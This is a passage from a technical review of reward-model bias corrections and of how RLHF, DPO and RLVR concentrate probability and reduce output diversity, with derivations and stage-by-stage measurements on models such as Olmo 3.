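A developer can correct a finished reward model without retraining it. A typical reward model turns the text into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them, w · h plus a constant. Fein and colleagues average h over padded answers and over short ones, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They scale it to length one, call it p, and subtract that part of h before computing the score:

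$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With α = 1, the corrected score no longer depends on how far an answer lies along p. On new prompts with 64 candidate answers each, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the top-scoring candidate was correct 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed on agreement with users, because removing the agreement direction also reduced agreement with users who were right.

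*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) identifies neurons whose activity correlates with one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt. When the reward model scores an answer, the method fixes these neurons at their median values, so they contribute the same for every answer. It changes 1.7% of the neurons in the reward model GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX.

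The correction had modest effects. On pairs where the plainer answer was better, GRM's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while FsfairX's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. When Shinoda and colleagues used corrected GRM scores to train Llama 3 with DPO, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, but its answers didn't get shorter. A stronger correction for length alone raised FsfairX's accuracy to 80% on pairs where the plainer answer was better, but it overcorrected, cutting accuracy from 88% to 60% on pairs where the more stylish answer was better.

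*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights w and leaves h unchanged. For a linear score, this is equivalent to the probe correction, since subtracting a direction from h or from w gives the same result. The two methods differ in how they choose the direction and strength. BiasReducer uses natural differences between answers and controlled rewrites to learn how the reward model represents length, confidence, flattery and other features. It prepares a correction for each feature in advance, then ranks the features by how much they influence the scores on a new dataset and applies at most a few of the corrections. This last step doesn't require knowing which answers people preferred.

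Across five reward models, BiasReducer raised average accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The biggest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, was on pairs from Arena where style and the human preference conflict. Random guessing would score 50% on these pairs, so removing the bias towards style did not give the reward models the ability to recognise substance.

Developers willing to retrain have more options. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues gave a reward model two outputs, trained one to absorb the effect of formatting, and relied on the other for quality. Bold text then won 50.5% of the time instead of 89%, and lists 53% instead of 92.5%, with little change in accuracy. Deleting all pairs with these formats removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) reports that its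 training method raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%, so reducing bias need not lower accuracy.

Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious features, and pick the winner at random. In one test, they trained a small language model on data in which the better answer usually had more emoji, then tested it on data where it usually had fewer. Accuracy was 59.3% with 500 randomly chosen ties and 68.4% with the 500 ties on which the uncorrected model showed the strongest preference for one answer.

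An experiment by Liu and colleagues provides the most direct evidence that a reward model's bias reaches the finished text. They trained two language models by reinforcement learning, once with an uncorrected reward model and once with the same reward model after BiasReducer's edits. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results for quality, from 1 to 10, and for unnecessary verbosity.

| Language model | Reward used in training | Quality | Verbosity | Average words |
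|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None yet | 4.24 | 0.53 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Uncorrected | 4.29 | 0.74 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Corrected | 4.53 | 0.58 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None yet | 3.85 | 0.66 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Uncorrected | 4.02 | 0.70 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Corrected | 4.01 | 0.55 | 291 |

Training with the uncorrected reward lengthened Qwen's answers by 57 words and barely changed their quality, while the corrected reward added 11 words and improved quality more. Only the reward differed between the two training runs, so the comparison shows that the reward caused the difference, at least for this reward model and these two small language models. Claude's ratings may have their own biases, but the word counts don't depend on those ratings.

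## Why maximising reward concentrates probability

Mode collapse can occur even when the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences perfectly. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which gives the probabilities that ideal training would reach. In that solution, at the KL penalty strengths developers commonly use, a response with a modestly higher reward than another becomes far more probable.

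### The exact solution

For a single prompt, ideal training would find the probabilities π(y) that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \; - \; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

This is the RLHF objective written out as sums, with the added condition that the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines, using a Lagrange multiplier λ to handle that constraint. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so the same equation holds for every answer:

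$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy gives each answer its probability in the reference model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and divided by the total Z so that the probabilities add up to one. DPO has the same optimum. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, that control theorists reached it in 2005 and 2007, and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

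Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

So the odds between two answers depend only on their odds in the reference model, the gap between their rewards, and β.

### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an accurate reward model scores A higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Training with β = 0.1 multiplies that gap by ten in the exponent, so the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 among raters. It therefore gives A about 98% of the time.

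The table shows how often the ideal model would give A for other majorities and other values of β.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version for two answers. If a share p of raters prefers answer y to the alternative, then

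$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the model reproduces the raters' split only when β = 1 and the reference model gives the options equal probability. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. They use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a minority preference all but disappears.

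The KL penalty does so little here because it is limited even for a complete collapse. Moving from an even split to A every time adds a penalty of β ln 2, or 0.07 at β = 0.1, but raises the average reward by half the gap, or 0.20, so even total collapse would score better than the even split. With a 51% majority, the average reward rises by only 0.02, which is less than the penalty, and the best compromise is a partial shift to choosing A 60% of the time.

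The concentration also depends on the number of alternatives. If eight jokes start out equally likely and one of them beats each of the others with 60% of raters, it ends up with 89% of the probability at β = 0.1. With a thousand jokes, it gets only about 5%. Responses to a short question with a few natural answers therefore collapse onto a single text much more easily than responses to a request for a long story.

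Even when no single text dominates, a feature that raters prefer can. Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers have headings, 60% of raters prefer headings, and answers with and without them otherwise score alike. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the share with headings to 86%. This result doesn't depend on how many different answers have headings, so the formula can flatten style without making any two answers identical.

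Slocum and colleagues use their result to argue that someone with no strong preference between two synonyms would choose each about half the time, but the optimal model would use one of them nearly always. This is true at β = 0.01 if a 51% majority prefers one word. At β = 0.1, the same majority gives that word only a 60% share, and an exact tie between the words leaves their relative probabilities unchanged at any β.

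Amplifying a majority preference can be right. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. If A really is better and 40% of raters misjudged the pair, always giving A corrects their errors, as a majority vote would. But if the 40% simply have different tastes, always giving A removes an answer they had reason to want.

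The loss of diversity can also affect problems with a single right answer. In another example from Slocum and colleagues, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but one hard problem can only be solved with coordinates. If the reference model favours neither method and β = 0.1, the optimal model would need an average of about 59 attempts to try coordinates once.

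These figures assume rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a gap of 0.41 means a 60% majority. The solution depends only on r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Developers often rescale rewards before training, so a published β is little help in judging how concentrated the target is unless the reward scale is also known.

### Small gaps and ties

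*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) uses the formula for the odds to explain two ways the solution can lack variety. The first occurs when answers are equally likely in the reference model but have slightly different rewards, because a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a setting the paper describes as common, the higher-reward answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

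In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, training with a small penalty weight β collapsed the distribution onto the output with the highest reward. A large β covered the good outputs better but also gave more probability to bad ones. A developer therefore can't simply raise β to restore variety, because the penalty also preserves the reference model's mistakes.

The second result applies when rewards are equal, as they often are in RLVR, where every correct answer may score 1 and every wrong answer 0. The exponential factor is then the same for all correct answers, so their odds relative to each other stay the same as in the reference model. Training removes the wrong answers, but if one correct method was 15 times as likely as another before training, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β.

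This second result means that the optimum adds no variety, which does not by itself imply a loss of variety. If the reference model spreads probability evenly across the correct answers, so does the optimum. The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its mathematics supports, since equal rewards produce a collapsed solution only when the reference model already strongly favours one correct answer.

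When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer ends up more probable. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the reference model favoured an output with a reward of 0.75 over one with a reward of 1, by odds of about 7 to 1. By the formula, the tipping point, where the two are equally probable, is β ≈ 0.13. The lower-reward output was more probable at β = 0.15, and the higher-reward output was more probable at β = 0.10. Both keep a substantial share of the probability in a narrow range around the tipping point, but a real prompt has many answers, and each pair has its own tipping point.

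GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to reply with either 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned the same reward, 1, if it was correctly formatted. Across several values of β and random starting points, the model ended up giving only one number in all but one of the ordinary training runs. In most of them that number was 1, which the model already favoured before training.

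The collapse in this experiment was probably more severe than the closed-form solution predicts. If the untrained model produced 1 three times as often as 2, and both earned the same reward, the optimal policy would keep that ratio rather than produce 1 every time. The closed-form solution also can't explain any run that settled on 2, because 1 should have remained more likely. Something in the training process seems to have narrowed the output further.

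### What typicality bias adds

The ties in the previous examples were exact, but raters who favour familiar text would break them. Recall that Zhang and colleagues modelled the reward as an answer's true usefulness plus α log π_ref(y), where α is the weight that raters give to typicality. Putting this reward into the closed-form solution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

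Dividing the term α log π_ref(y) by β and exponentiating it gives π_ref(y) to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the π_ref(y) already in the formula gives a power of 1 + α/β, which is above 1. The last factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so the trained model's probabilities for them are proportional to the reference model's raised to this power. This has the same effect as applying a low temperature to whole answers. Typicality therefore breaks ties in favour of the answers the reference model was already most likely to write.

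Suppose two coffee jokes are equally funny, and one is twice as likely as the other in the reference model. With Zhang and colleagues' lower estimate of α, 0.57, and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. The odds rise from 2:1 to about 104:1, and the more typical joke appears 99% of the time.

That calculation illustrates the mechanism but isn't a prediction, because the fitted α applies to per-token averages, not whole answers. If both jokes are 50 tokens long, a factor of two in total likelihood is a difference of only 0.014 in log-likelihood per token. With the fitted reward, the odds would rise from 2:1 to only 2.2:1, and the typical joke's share from 67% to 68%.

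The effect could still be large for answers that differ more. A joke whose tokens average half a unit higher in log-likelihood would gain a further factor of about 17 over its rival, even on the per-token scale. The size of the bias also depends on how the scale of the helpfulness ratings behind α compares with that of a particular reward model.

The single exponent also requires the same model to be used for measuring typicality and for the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, but developers normally use an SFT model in the KL penalty. Training would then multiply the SFT model's probabilities by a power of the base model's. The result would still favour typical text, but it would no longer be just a sharpened version of either model.

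### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward with no KL penalty puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration. They argue that the penalty prevents this and explains why RLHF can preserve the fluency and diversity of the original model.

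They argue that the closed-form solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and the trained model is the updated belief. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) makes the objection more directly, arguing that the optimum assigns every possible action a nonzero probability, so there is no mode collapse.

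An exponential is never zero, so with finite rewards and β above zero, any answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. But at β = 0.1, if 80% of raters prefer A, the probability of B is one in a million, which is too low to benefit a user who asks for a joke. Even with a 60% majority, five requests in a row would all get A about 92% of the time, which counts as mode collapse here because the definition concerns concentration.

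The comparison with Bayes' rule doesn't support the objection either, because strong evidence can make an updated belief extremely narrow. When β is small, even a slight difference in reward acts as strong evidence. Korbak and colleagues are right that the penalty rules out complete collapse at the optimum, and with a large enough β it can preserve a lot of variety. Whether it does so in practice depends on the size of β relative to the differences in reward.

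Changing the type of penalty doesn't necessarily help. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with another divergence from a broad family still leaves the reference model's preferences in the solution. They also report that when Llama-2-7B generated two answers to a prompt, the reference model usually assigned one a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They take this as a sign that preference collapse happens in practice.

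That evidence is weaker than it looks. As Xiao and colleagues themselves say, the probability of a text tends to fall exponentially with its length, so the odds between two answers of different lengths will often be extreme. Even when the odds between any two particular texts are extreme, a model can still write something different every time, because it has so many texts to choose from.

### Collapse during training

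The closed-form solution describes where ideal training would end. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how probabilities change along the way. They consider the reward term on its own, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the expected return. Their simplified learner has one adjustable number for each possible answer and improves by tiny, exact steps. For answers i and j, they prove that

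$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here t is training time, p_i is the current probability of answer i, and a_i is its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. The advantage is multiplied by the probability because the model learns from its own samples and samples common answers more often. An answer that is slightly ahead therefore gets a larger push, becomes more common, and gets a still larger push.

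Training to maximise reward can favour a common answer over a better one. Suppose a model gives answer B, with a reward of 0.9, 90% of the time. It gives A, with a reward of 1, and C, with a reward of 0, 5% of the time each. The average reward is 0.86, so B's advantage is 0.04 and A's is 0.14. Training multiplies each advantage by the answer's probability, which gives 0.036 for B and 0.007 for A, so B pulls further ahead even though A is better. Once C has nearly disappeared, B scores below the average, and training with exact gradients starts to favour A. If the developer stops before then, A can end up further behind B than it started.

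Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable under this objective, even between answers with equal rewards. Their equation supports a weaker claim. If every answer had the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change. If two correct answers score 1 and the rest score 0, the push separating the two equals the difference between their probabilities times the share of wrong answers. This push weakens as the model learns to avoid mistakes, so the two probabilities keep diverging, but more and more slowly.

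Random noise in real training probably makes this concentration worse. Each update uses a limited number of sampled answers, so one of two equally good answers will sometimes appear more often by chance and get more reinforcement. An answer that becomes rare enough may stop appearing in the samples, and the model then gets no reward for it. This would explain why most of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs ended on 1 but some ended on a different answer.

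Sinha and colleagues tested ordinary training on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. They used GRPO, which compares several attempts from the same model, and added a bonus for varied behaviour. The trained system still concentrated most of its probability on one region. The grid is a toy problem, but its four regions are symmetrical, so a difference in reward can't explain the result.

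The theorem applies to training on the reward alone. With a KL penalty, exact training would stop at the closed-form solution instead of continuing to a single answer. Sinha and colleagues say that the penalty opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning. Both they and GX-Chen and colleagues propose changes to the reward that would spread probability more evenly over good answers.

### Where real training departs from the theory

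Developers usually stop training well before the model reaches the optimum, partly because the reward model becomes less reliable as the language model's outputs become less like the reward model's training data. Stopping early keeps the model closer to its starting point and can preserve variety that training to the optimum would remove. Xiao and colleagues accept this, but add that stopping early can't eliminate the bias, because training still moves the model towards a biased target.

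*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a given distance from the reference. If so, β is less informative about a finished model than the formulas suggest, and the total amount of training may be more informative. Korbak and colleagues also mention that the Bayesian account doesn't explain why, in experiments at Anthropic, the average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

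Researchers also disagree about how much of the collapse comes from the target itself. Maximising the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the trained model to the target, which is the closed-form solution, averaged over the trained model's own answers. This penalises the model heavily for giving answers that are very unlikely under the target, but relatively lightly for leaving out one of several good groups of answers. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of diversity in models trained to reason to this asymmetry in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*.

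GX-Chen and colleagues respond to the general form of this argument by saying that the asymmetry matters mainly when a model is too simple to match its target. A single bell curve can't match two separate peaks, so it fits only one, but a flexible distribution can match both. Language models are very flexible, which favours this view of the optimum. But a model that stops well short of the optimum could still have dropped some good answers.

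Finally, the formulas treat each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a preference it learns in one context can appear in others. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins may be an example, since they spread beyond the personality that OpenAI had rewarded for them. The closed-form solution can't predict this spread because it gives goblins no advantage on prompts where the reward doesn't favour them.

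## At which training stage variety is lost

Theory gives reasons to expect both preference tuning and reinforcement learning to narrow a model's output, but it doesn't show how much of the lost variety in a finished assistant is due to each. To measure this, researchers save a copy of the model after each training stage, give every copy the same prompts many times, and compare how much the answers vary. The results point to different stages in different models. In one well-documented case, most of the variety disappeared during SFT, before any preference tuning.

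### Measuring variety

Suppose someone asks a model four times which pet to get. It replies "Get a dog", "Get a dog", "Adopt a puppy" and "Keep some fish". How varied these answers are depends on the measure.

The simplest measure counts distinct word sequences. Eight of the 12 words in the replies are distinct, and so are six of the eight two-word sequences. Researchers usually average over sequences of one to five words and correct for length, because longer texts repeat more words by chance. This measure counts "Adopt a puppy" as mostly new, although the advice is nearly the same as "Get a dog".

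Embedding distance measures how much answers differ in meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For simplicity, suppose the dog and puppy answers all have a similarity of 1 with each other and 0 with the fish answer. Three of the six pairs then have a distance of 0 and three have a distance of 1, so the average distance is 0.5.

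The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The λs are the eigenvalues of the similarity table, divided by the number of answers. Four identical answers score 1, and four unrelated ones score 4. In the example, the nonzero eigenvalues are ¾ and ¼, so the score is about 1.75.

Collision probability is the chance that two independent answers match. If the four replies reflect the model's true probabilities, the chance of getting the same wording twice is (½)² + (¼)² + (¼)², or 0.375. If "dog" and "puppy" count as the same answer, the chance of a match is (¾)² + (¼)², or 0.625. Dividing 1 by each figure gives another estimate of the effective number of answers, 2.7 by wording and 1.6 by meaning.

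None of these measures accounts for quality, and their results depend on which answers they compare. A model that always gives the same reply to a given prompt has no variety within a prompt, but its replies can still vary widely across prompts. If ten such models each give a different joke when asked for one, there is also a lot of variety across models. Most research on training stages measures variety within a prompt.

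### Comparing SFT with RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained Meta's base model LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on Reddit users' own summaries and then by RLHF with β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts from both the SFT and RLHF versions.

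RLHF greatly reduced variety among answers to the same prompt, measured by distinct word sequences and by embedding distance. A third measure, which uses a language model to judge whether answers imply or contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference. Variety across prompts also fell, but much less. When Kirk and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, variety across prompts stayed the same or rose on the first two measures. The reward model alone therefore doesn't explain the drop across prompts, and the reinforcement learning must have contributed.

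Raising the KL penalty coefficient, β, reduced variety among responses to the same prompt. This was unexpected, because a very large β should return the model to its SFT version, which was more varied. Real training evidently departed from the ideal solution in this case, so a developer can't count on a stronger penalty to preserve variety.

In a separate task, following general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF in their initial tests. They suggest that their measures suit short texts, and that the RLHF model's longer answers confused the comparison. The SFT model for this task was trained on outputs from text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, so another possible explanation is that it had already picked up that model's narrowness, leaving RLHF less variety to remove. Kirk and colleagues' results can't test this because they didn't compare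 either model's variety with the base model's.

### Variety in single tokens

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, measured variety one token at a time by comparing the entropy of OpenAI's models, or how widely each spreads its probability over the next token. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model didn't consistently have higher entropy than the SFT or RLHF versions.

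A commenter on the post objected that next-token entropy can miss repetition that readers notice. Even if every story ends in a wedding party, the model may still have many choices for each word. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* supports the distinction, reporting that SFT and reward-based training affect token-level variety and the variety of whole outputs differently.

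Small changes per token can still add up. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. The SFT model had a branching factor of 2.35. DPO lowered it to 2.17, and PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, lowered it to 2.19. Over 100 tokens, the drop to 2.17 reduces the effective number of continuations by a factor of about 2,900. The similar results suggest that the choice between DPO and PPO matters little here. In a comparison of OLMo-2 models on story writing, however, the effects of SFT and DPO depended on the training recipe and model size.

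### Olmo 3 at each stage

The most detailed evidence comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released copies from every stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. The versions belong to three lines:

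- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million examples from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
- **Instruct** answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO. The developers applied RLVR directly to the base model.

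The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in SFT, and DPO made little further difference. Instruct lost much more in DPO than Think did, partly because it had more variety left after SFT. DPO also removed a larger share of what remained, 37% for Instruct and about 11% for Think.

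The averages combine tasks with very different results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO increased Instruct's variety by 21% of the base level, and RLVR then removed 37%. On summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, Instruct lost 20% in SFT and 53% in DPO.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affects the stage at which variety is lost. Think's two teachers may have taught it a narrow range of answers, while Instruct's broader sources preserved more variety. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in content and format, and no experiment changed only the number of teachers. The paper's detailed figures also contradict its claim that Think lost more in SFT on every task. Instruct lost more on WildBench, a collection of real user requests, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a required format.

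Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had only 38% of the base model's variety, and Instruct's SFT raised this to 62%. The 38% loss in the table is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT. Retraining a model that has already lost variety may work differently from training a base model, so the two lines aren't directly comparable. The rise from 38% to 62% does show that SFT can increase variety as well as reduce it.

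### Similar meanings in more varied words

The answers mainly lost variety in meaning. Average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to 1.8. But the answers often contained more distinct word sequences. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AI judge also preferred its stories to the base model's 97% of the time.

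Some of the increase in varied wording may come from the assistant repeating itself less than the base model does. The measure pools all the words in the 16 answers, so repetition within a single answer also lowers the score. Base models often get stuck in loops, and the Conjecture post describes an older one repeating the same three or four sentences. An assistant that avoids loops would score higher even if its 16 stories differed from each other no more than the base model's. On GSM8K, where answers are short, Think's score for distinct sequences fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

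The sampling temperature doesn't explain the loss of variety in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. The lower setting reduced the embedding distance between the base model's outputs by 11% on average, so the comparison slightly understates how much variety training removed.

### Turning off the reasoning

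Think's answers could be alike because the model always reasons before it replies, and its reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, which made the model answer directly. If the reasoning caused the similarity, variety should have returned.

Removing the model's written-out reasoning restored little or no variety on 12 of the 15 tasks. Embedding distance rose by at most 0.05 on these tasks, and on some it fell. Accuracy dropped by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For these 12 tasks, the model seems to have learned the narrowness in training, rather than producing it by writing out its reasoning.

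The paper says that variety didn't recover on any task, but its own figures for summaries disagree:

| Summaries of | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| BBC articles | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

When the finished Think model worked without reasoning, it regained most of the lost variety on two of the three summary tasks, but its summaries got worse. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, an AI judge preferred them to the reference summaries 50% of the time, down from 98%. Some of the recovered variety therefore probably comes from mistakes. The model also hadn't been trained to summarise without reasoning, so the test can't show how a model trained to do so would behave.

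### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

A model that stops making mistakes loses variety, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this from a real narrowing of good answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety among all 16 answers with the variety among the correct ones on six tasks where a program can check the answer.

How much of the lost variety was among correct answers depended heavily on the task. On IFEval, 83% of the loss remained when only correct answers were counted, so the model had narrowed even among those. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics and under 10% for HumanEval, where most of the base model's variety came from broken programs. The average embedding distance was 0.411 among all the base model's HumanEval programs, but only 0.123 among those that worked.

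These comparisons over-represent easy problems because they require at least two correct answers to the same prompt. The base model solved few of the HumanEval problems, and the ones it solved twice may have had an obvious solution, so the HumanEval figure could understate how much training narrowed the range of working programs. The stage losses in the earlier table include incorrect answers, so part of Think's 62% loss in SFT is the removal of errors.

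### Does RLVR preserve variety?

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm to variety, because most of the RL-Zero models hadn't changed much in other ways either. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on a single try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Many of the 15 tasks also had nothing to do with their training, and there is no particular reason why rewarding correct mathematics would change how a model writes stories.

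After longer training on code, one RL-Zero model's HumanEval score rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. The average distance between all its programs rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439, but the average distance between working programs fell from 0.123 to 0.071. The working programs had become more alike, which the overall average did not show.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured only correct answers and found much more narrowing. They used problems with several valid solutions, such as colouring the points of a graph so that no two neighbours match. A program checked each answer and identified which solution the model had found, so a change of wording couldn't pass for a new solution. Their measure was one minus the collision probability among correct answers.

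In Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training methods and five kinds of problem. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one method, that number fell to as few as 22. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the feedback loop described in the previous section.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning also reduced the number of different answers a model tried on questions it had never answered correctly. No answer to those questions had earned a reward, so the narrowing seems to have spread from the questions the model could solve.

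Leading commercial models also show very little variety on these problems. GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight correct answers to each of 128 graph problems, but these included only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. This result doesn't show which training stage was responsible, because OpenAI hasn't released the model's earlier checkpoints.

### Learning from human answers

If SFT always narrowed a model, training on varied human answers would narrow it too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this with the collision ratio:

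$$R = \frac{\text{collision probability of the model's answers}}{\text{collision probability of human answers}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers match each other as often as people's do. At a ratio of 2, the model has half as many effective choices as people, and below 1 its answers are more varied than people's.

The experiments used four small assistants with 2 to 4 billion parameters. In one experiment, each model answered questions from three large opinion surveys as a member of a given demographic group. Before further training, three of the four gave considerably less varied answers than real respondents, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. SFT on about 3,000 or more human answers brought every model's median ratio to within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

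Fine-tuning on smaller datasets could reduce variety further. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, began closest to the human level, but its median ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 early in training before it recovered. A developer who tried only a little fine-tuning might therefore wrongly conclude that SFT always reduces variety.

For programming problems, the ratio used average structural similarity instead of exact matches, which are rare in longer texts. Before SFT, the four models' median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 is the human level. The two Qwen models wrote programs with more varied structures than human programmers did, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. SFT on human programs moved all four ratios towards 1.

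The paper also proves a limit on how far a model's variety can be from that of its target:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

Here p is the distribution of human answers, q is the model's distribution and C is the collision probability. SFT trains the model to reduce the divergence on the right, so a model that closely fits the human distribution must also match its variety. If the divergence is 0.01, the collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

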